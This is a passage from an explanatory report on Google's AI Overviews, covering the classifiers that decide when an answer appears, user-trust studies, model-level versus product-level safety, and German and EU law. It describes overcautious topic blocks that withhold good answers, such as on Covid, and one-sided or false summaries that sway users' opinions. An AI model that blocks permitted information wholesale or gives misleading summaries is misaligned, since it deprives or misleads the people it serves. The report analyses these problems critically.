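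The Pew researchers collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after the original searches. Some pages may have gained or lost an overview by then, and some links that people had clicked may have disappeared. Google dismissed the findings as the product of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. PPC Land reports that Seer Interactive, a marketing firm, found that click rates for ads on queries with overviews fell 68% between June 2024 and September 2025. Agarwal and Sen found no change in ad clicks when they hid overviews, so something else may have caused much of the drop. But their participants clicked on ads only about twice per 100 qualifying searches, too rarely for the experiment to rule out a moderate effect.

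### Trust, reliance and opinions

A wrong answer is more likely to do harm if people believe it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this using AI answers that were almost always wrong. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and participants could always decline to answer. In the last of their five experiments, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as an overview does. These are the results for participants who had no money at stake:

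| Participant's response | No AI answer | AI answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 35% | 1% |
| Right | 27% | 7% |
| Wrong (the remainder) | 38% | 92% |

Other participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. When they saw an AI answer, they declined to answer 7% of the time and were right 14% of the time, still much worse than when they saw none. In an earlier experiment without money at stake, access to AI raised people's average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

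Without the AI's answer, people often recognized that they didn't know. A trigger classifier that withholds a bad answer can therefore keep users aware that they don't know, as well as prevent a specific error. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in search, because the comparison group had no page of links and the researchers deliberately chose questions that their model got wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right.

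*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) tested a search tool that gave both right and wrong answers. According to Aral and colleagues, people finished in half the time and were about as accurate as with traditional search when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Most people who made a mistake got the same question wrong, one the researchers had designed to be difficult. A trigger classifier that withheld the answer to that question could have prevented many of the errors while keeping most of the time savings. Highlighting the model's confidence also reduced overreliance without slowing people down.

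In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Aral and colleagues randomly showed people generated search results with or without references. They found that references increased trust even when the links were wrong or invented, especially among people with less education and those who worked outside technology. A product that checked only for citations before showing an answer could still show one whose links were wrong or invented. The experiment measured trust, though, and people don't always act on answers they say they trust.

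A summary can also influence opinions without adding any information to the page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults mock search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasized only the benefits or only the harms, using material already in the results below.

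Attitudes moved toward the summary's position by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. Support for related policies moved by 0.34 points when the summary emphasized harms, but the change was not statistically significant when the summary emphasized benefits. Placing the summary in the middle of the page instead of at the top weakened its effect on attitudes but made no significant difference to policy views.

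As with the liver-test overview, the problem was what the summaries left out, which a sentence-by-sentence check would probably miss. Real overviews may be more balanced, and participants answered the survey immediately after viewing a static page. The results show that a one-sided summary can shift views, but not how often Google's overviews do so or how long the change lasts.

### The missing threshold experiment

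No public experiment appears to have varied the threshold a search engine uses to decide whether to show an AI answer. None appears to have compared three ways of withholding an answer in search: showing only links, adding a notice, and explaining the reason. Agarwal and Sen tested only the links-only version, using an extension that removed overviews without telling the user.

The closest experiment, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), concerns financial advice from an AI. It analyzed the choices of 455 people who each made eight decisions. One group always received advice. The other was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions,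 when both groups received advice.

Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, 53% of the recommendations led to a switch when the AI sometimes held back, compared with 38% when it always advised. Among everyone else, the rate was 68% when it sometimes held back and 73% when it always advised, a difference that could be due to chance. The knowledgeable group also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes held back. The researchers offer this as an explanation for the 15-point increase, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2 percentage points.

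If search users react similarly, withholding one answer could affect how they treat the next. The display rule is applied to each query separately, so it would not account for this effect. But Wolczynski and colleagues withheld advice at random, and all the advice people received was sound, so their results can't be used to decide where to set a threshold.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites chatbot studies in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how often users encounter refusals, and suggests that an occasional refusal may look like caution while repeated ones may look like incompetence. This research may not apply to search users, who, unlike chatbot users, often don't know that they were refused an AI answer.

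Search companies can run the missing experiment, which would give random groups of users the same system with different thresholds for showing an AI answer. Baidu tested its AI search system against its older one on 1% of its traffic, and *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports small gains in engagement, including a 0.52% increase in the time users spent. That test compared whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

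The analysis would have to focus on the searches where the thresholds led to different decisions. Suppose two thresholds disagreed on 5% of searches, and each extra overview removed 0.24 clicks. The average across all searches would differ by only 0.012 clicks, which would be easy to miss. The estimate from Agarwal and Sen can't replace a test of thresholds, because it averages over all the overviews that Google showed, including many that would have passed a much stricter threshold.

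Outside researchers could test a stricter gate without Google's help. A browser extension could check each overview against its cited pages and hide those that scored below a randomly assigned threshold. It could show some users nothing in place of a hidden overview, others a notice, and others a short reason. The researchers could then test what people had learned, which clicks and satisfaction ratings don't measure. Researchers could test a looser gate by revealing overviews that Google suppressed, but this would be harder because Google may have suppressed some of them for being harmful.

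## Whether safety responsibility belongs at this layer

A company can reduce harm from AI-generated answers by training the model, by controlling when the product shows an answer, or by designing the page so that readers notice mistakes. Large companies usually do all three to some extent, but they still have to choose which to rely on when a wrong answer could hurt someone.

### The case for the product layer

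Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that people can rarely judge whether an AI model is safe without knowing how someone will use it. In one of their examples, phishing, a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that defenses against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in the scanners that email services already run.

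A trigger classifier is outside the model and can use information that didn't exist when the company trained the model, such as today's search results or a story that broke an hour ago. It also serves one known product. A detailed answer about drug doses might suit a tool for pharmacists but not the top of a page that anyone can open. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call work on a model's general behavior "upstream" safety and work on a system in its setting "downstream" safety. Engineers assessing a self-driving car, for example, consider the roads, speed limits and weather where it will drive. Whether to show an overview is a downstream question.

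The phishing argument only partly supports trigger classifiers. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse. They set aside the harm to people who rely on flawed medical or legal advice, a central danger of a wrong overview, and said that studying models makes sense for that problem. A classifier also lacks much of the context they had in mind. For example, a nurse and a person in crisis might type the same question about an overdose. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that misuse is easier to detect afterward, because an analyst can review hundreds of requests from one account, but a trigger classifier has to decide almost instantly, often from a single query.

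Speed is a stronger argument for the product layer. A company can change a rule in the gate within hours, as the liver-test removals suggest, while retraining and retesting a model takes much longer. But a rule added in a hurry may be crude, and it can stay in place long after the reason for it has passed.

Users lose less when a search engine withholds an overview than when a chatbot refuses to answer, because the links remain. In a 2026 ruling on a false overview, a German court found that overviews aren't essential to using the internet, since links already make the mass of information manageable. The court used this finding to deny Google a legal protection, but the finding also supports cautious gating, because a company needs less justification for withholding a summary that people can manage without.

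### Objections to relying on the gate

A trigger classifier protects users only within its own product. Users could still get a generated answer about liver tests through AI Mode, and in 2024 Gemini models gave developers answers to election prompts that the Gemini app blocked. If Google had trained the model to explain the limits of a normal liver result, the improvement could have reached users of every product built on it. Different products do need different rules, since a researcher studying election misinformation may need a model that answers, but that doesn't justify withdrawing an answer from one product while offering it to the same person one click away. A company could run one shared safety check across its consumer products and let each product set its own rule about usefulness.

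Another objection is that the same decision affects both safety and profit. According to PPC Land, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that overviews increase queries of the types that show them by over 10%. Google sells ads inside overviews in 12 countries, and Xu and colleagues found its ads elsewhere on pages with overviews, sometimes above the overview. Staff under pressure to increase use could lower the threshold for a risky topic, and outsiders would see only a higher trigger rate.

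Google reduces this conflict somewhat by keeping ads out of overviews on health, finance and politics. Moving safety into the model wouldn't remove it, because the same company trains the model under the same pressure. Separating the two decisions would help more, and the safety check could then ignore engagement and have a veto that the product team can't override.

Topic blocks also withhold good answers. In 2024, for example, someone asking how long Covid symptoms usually last would almost always have got only links. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that models without enough context will refuse harmless requests "like an overzealous censor", and a crude topic rule has the same fault. Defenders of a block can reply that links to a health service are better than a summary with a small chance of a serious error. The display rule supports this argument for drug doses, where the possible harm is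 large, but gives much less support for blocking an entire disease, so the argument is a better defense of narrow rules.

Outsiders can't inspect the gate, as Xu and colleagues stress, but they can't inspect how Google trains its models either. The gate is easier to audit in one respect, because its visible result is a yes or a no, which researchers can count. Researchers found the unannounced change on Covid by running the same queries twice. To find out whether a model had become slightly worse at explaining Covid, they would have needed experts to grade its answers. Secrecy is therefore a better argument for disclosure than for moving the decision elsewhere.

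### Errors that several layers miss

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Cullen considers blanket statements in either direction unhelpful. For search, this suggests training the model to notice false premises and missing evidence, using the trigger classifier for risks that depend on the day's news or the product, and designing the page so that readers can check for remaining problems.

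Several layers protect users better when they fail on different queries. Suppose 1,000 queries have no good answer. The model answers 20% of them anyway, and the gate alone would let 20% through. If the two failures are unrelated, 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 40 bad answers reach users.

Now suppose that 100 of the queries lead to a convincing but misleading web page, and that each layer fails on 90% of those. Each layer still fails on 20% of all the queries, but more than twice as many bad answers get through.

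| Queries | Number | Failure rate of each layer | Bad answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a misleading page | 100 | 90% | 81 |
| Others | 900 | About 12% | About 13 |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | About 94 |

The answer about eating rocks could have passed every layer in this way, since even a user who followed the link would have found the same claim. A company that uses one language model both to write answers and to check them runs a similar risk, because the model may fail to detect its own errors.

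Some checks complement each other. Xu and colleagues found that the websites overviews cited were, on average, more credible than the other first-page results, but about one claim in nine lacked support in the cited pages. The researchers concluded that source quality and support for claims are largely independent. Checking sources and checking claims should therefore catch different errors, which makes it worth running both checks.

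Adding layers can also weaken each one. The team that trains the model may expect the gate to block risky questions, while the team that runs the gate assumes the model will add the right warning. To prevent this, a company can test each layer with the others switched off and then test the whole system on the queries where more than one layer failed. It could also assign each known type of error to one team.

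### Training a safer answer

OpenAI has moved part of its safety work away from its older approach, which trained models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the prompt seemed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) calls that approach brittle when the user's intent is unclear. For example, the same question about fireworks could come from someone preparing a display or someone building a bomb.

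OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 on the safety of its output. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a reward that penalizes responses that break safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious violations. Safe responses earn reward for being helpful, either by answering directly or by explaining what the model can't provide and suggesting alternatives. When asked for detailed firing specifications for fireworks, the older o3 model supplied them, while GPT-5 withheld them but referred the user to safety standards, the manufacturer's data and licensed professionals.

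In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, and its remaining unsafe answers were less severe. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI reports that the new training also did better in controlled experiments.

A trigger classifier that reads only the query has the weakness OpenAI was trying to fix, because it has to choose between showing an answer and showing nothing before any answer exists. Safer training would give a search engine a third option. For the liver question, an overview could explain that a normal result doesn't rule out disease and that ranges differ between patients, without listing bare numbers. This would be more useful than showing nothing and safer than the original overview.

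The comparison is limited because safe-completion training reduces content that breaks a safety policy, and the model may not classify a wrong answer based on a satirical page as unsafe. OpenAI also kept the other layers. Its diagram of GPT-5's safety system includes input analysis and content filtering as well as training.

### Liability for false overviews

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). The plaintiffs were a publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "yes" and connected the publishers to companies they had nothing to do with. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the first source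 the overview cited, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publishers.

German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has reported an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to the overviews, which it treated as Google's own statements. The overviews presented material in their own words and structure, and they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The usual rule could have left the publishers without a remedy, because they couldn't sue the linked websites for claims those sites had never made. Google argued that users know they should check AI-generated text, but the court answered that a speaker is still liable for a statement even if users can disprove it.

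The ruling affects gates in two ways. First, the court found that Google could compare an overview with its sources, a late check on the finished answer, and had failed to do so even after a complaint. The publishers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process the email and referred them to an online form. A similar overview was still appearing on February 10, and Google asked for more information on February 24.

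Second, the order prohibits the false statements whatever the search query. The text had disappeared by the time of the judgment, but the court held that the risk remained because the system could produce it again. If Google blocked only the reported query, it could still break the order when a differently worded query produced the same claim. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this kind of liability. In 2025, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's false statement, and in May 2026 a higher court in Hamm found a similar duty in unfair-competition law. A Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for a false overview but dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

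Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case over overviews that had pointed users to cheaper imitations of a company's perfumes. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court decided that users would see the text as search information rather than Google's own advertising. The law firm thinks the two rulings may be compatible, because each statement in the Berlin case linked to a matching search result, while the Munich overviews went well beyond their sources. The legal questions also differed, since the Munich case concerned whether Google was the author of false accusations and the Berlin case concerned whether it had used a trademark to sell something.

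Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from another law firm, favors the Berlin approach and warns that broad liability would encourage companies to restrict too much. The concern is reasonable because the Munich ruling increases the legal risk of showing a false answer, while nothing comparable penalizes a company for withholding a true one. Google might respond by showing no overview whenever someone searches for a company's name plus "scam". That would protect honest publishers, but also fraudulent shops that deserve accurate warnings. Users would still have the links, which would partly make up for the loss.

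The Munich decision is preliminary and open to appeal, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may address the wider question in the Hamm case. In the United States, a court refused in July to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that Google is liable.

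### Safety duties in European law

The EU's Digital Services Act places the most relevant safety duties on the company that runs the search engine. The EU can designate a search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users there. Its operator must then assess and reduce serious risks to public health, elections and fundamental rights, and pay for yearly independent audits. It must also assess those risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Lowering a trigger threshold so that more medical questions get AI answers could arguably count as such a launch, but the Act doesn't mention these thresholds.

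In August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, reports that OpenAI had counted about 159.1 million average monthly recipients of its search feature. A chatbot that nearly always answers and a search engine that answers selectively can therefore have the same duty to manage risk. Under the law, each company decides how much to rely on a trigger classifier to meet that duty.

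The EU AI Act instead divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work, as a school does when it gives pupils an AI search tool. Google provides both the Gemini models and the search product built on them. A smaller search engine that builds summaries on another company's model is the provider of its own system, but it relies on the other company to train the model. Most of a deployer's duties apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, which don't include answering ordinary searches.

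The Munich court described Google as a provider under the AI Act but based liability on German civil law. In the court's reading, the AI Act would have given the publishers only a right to complain to a regulator. In a briefing for the European Parliament, *Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence*, Negreiro found it still unclear whether Google was complying fully with either Act. She also noted that regulatory reasons had delayed overviews in France, so the law affected the eligibility stage of the gate there.

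### Competition rules and publisher opt-outs

Other legal action over AI Overviews concerns competition and payment for content. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set special rules for Google because the regulator has given it "strategic market status" in search. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on June 3, requires Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI, explain clearly how it uses that content, and attribute it properly. Britain's safety rules for search engines come from a different law, the Online Safety Act, and a different regulator, Ofcom.

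Google responded with a Search Console setting that excludes a whole website from its generative search features. PPC Land reports that sites are included by default, that a change takes one or two days, and that opting out doesn't stop Google from training models on the content. Controls for individual pages are due by March 3, 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, reported that the European Commission had sent publishers a questionnaire, due on August 28, asking whether the control was adequate.

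The European Commission's largest recent search decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), is also about competition. The Commission found that Google favors its own services, such as flight and shopping comparisons, over competitors' in search rankings. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, put the fine at €460 million and noted that the finding didn't cover AI Overviews. In the United States, a federal judge ruled for Google in antitrust suits by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske. Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, reports the judge's view that the claims rested on an "expectation", not an agreement with Google.

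None of these competition measures tests whether an overview is true. An overview can be dangerous even if it credits its sources properly and uses only publishers that chose to take part. Publishers that never agreed to be summarized can also lose visitors when the summary is accurate.

Opt-outs could make answers worse. According to PPC Land, six British charities reported falling traffic in August 2026, and visits to Blood Cancer UK's page on leukemia fell by 53%. A charity losing readers has a good reason to opt out, but Google might then summarize weaker pages on the same disease. If the charity stays in, it may lose readers who would have learned more from the full page. A trigger classifier could require higher confidence for medical topics where trusted sources have opted out.

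The British case also suggests that regulators should be skeptical when a company calls a control too difficult. In February 2026 Google said a detailed opt-out would be a substantial engineering challenge. A month later it announced it was developing one, and the CMA concluded that the burden was unlikely to be high, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*.

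### Proposals for transparency and appeals

Aral and colleagues want companies to publish quarterly figures on the share of queries that get AI summaries, by market and topic, along with error rates from internal tests. They also want governments to require audited "Answer Engine Transparency" reports, which would add measures such as unsupported claims and complaints by topic.

Such reports are more useful when their topics are narrow. Suppose Covid made up 5% of health queries. At the approximate rates in the audit by Aral and colleagues, the share of all health queries that showed an AI answer would have risen from about 49% in 2024 to 72% in 2025. If Google had kept its apparent block on Covid, the share would still have reached about 68%, so a report on "health" would barely have revealed one of the largest known changes to the gate. Companies should report sensitive subjects such as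 Covid, vaccines and abortion separately.

A published topic policy would list the subjects a company restricts and explain why. It would need to be more specific than "highly sensitive", but it wouldn't have to reveal the words that trigger a block. Auditors could test whether the company follows the policy, for instance by comparing how the product handles questions about politicians from different parties. A policy that states only aims would be much harder to test.

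A change log would help most by showing when a company made its decisions. If Google had recorded when it began showing overviews on Covid, researchers wouldn't have had to guess whether the change came before or after a presidential order. A company could report only the changes it expects to move the trigger rate for a listed topic by more than, say, 10 percentage points, since logging every small adjustment would bury the important ones. It could report emergency changes after a short delay. The log should cover relaxed rules as well as new restrictions, because relaxing a rule exposes users to new errors.

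A reason code is a short label that shows why the system withheld an answer, such as "few reliable sources", "sensitive topic" or "technical problem". It would improve on Google's unexplained notice with little extra work. A label could mislead if several signals contributed to one score, so the company would have to record which rule or check decided the outcome. The page could show these labels only to users who ask. Companies should test them first, since "sensitive topic" beside a politician's name might look like an accusation.

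Researcher access would reveal more than any of these notices about whether the gate makes good decisions. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large search engines to study serious risks in the EU. Aral and colleagues also propose legally protected access to interfaces built for auditing. Such an interface could accept a researcher's own test queries and return the decision, the reason code and any withheld text. This would help outsiders measure how often the gate blocks good answers, which ordinary audits seldom reveal, without exposing anyone's search history. Researchers would need to repeat some queries in the public product to confirm that the interface behaves the same way.

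Appeals have to serve different groups. Someone falsely accused in an overview needs the claim removed quickly and under every wording, and the Munich publishers' experience suggests that an online form isn't enough. A person searching for medical information is unlikely to wait for an appeal about one missing summary, but a patient charity could usefully challenge a rule that blocks a whole disease. Aral and colleagues suggest a fast appeal when answers systematically under-cite authoritative sources. A similar process for topic blocks could require the company to reply by a fixed date and publish the result. This process would depend on the other measures, because a charity has to know that a rule exists before it can challenge it.
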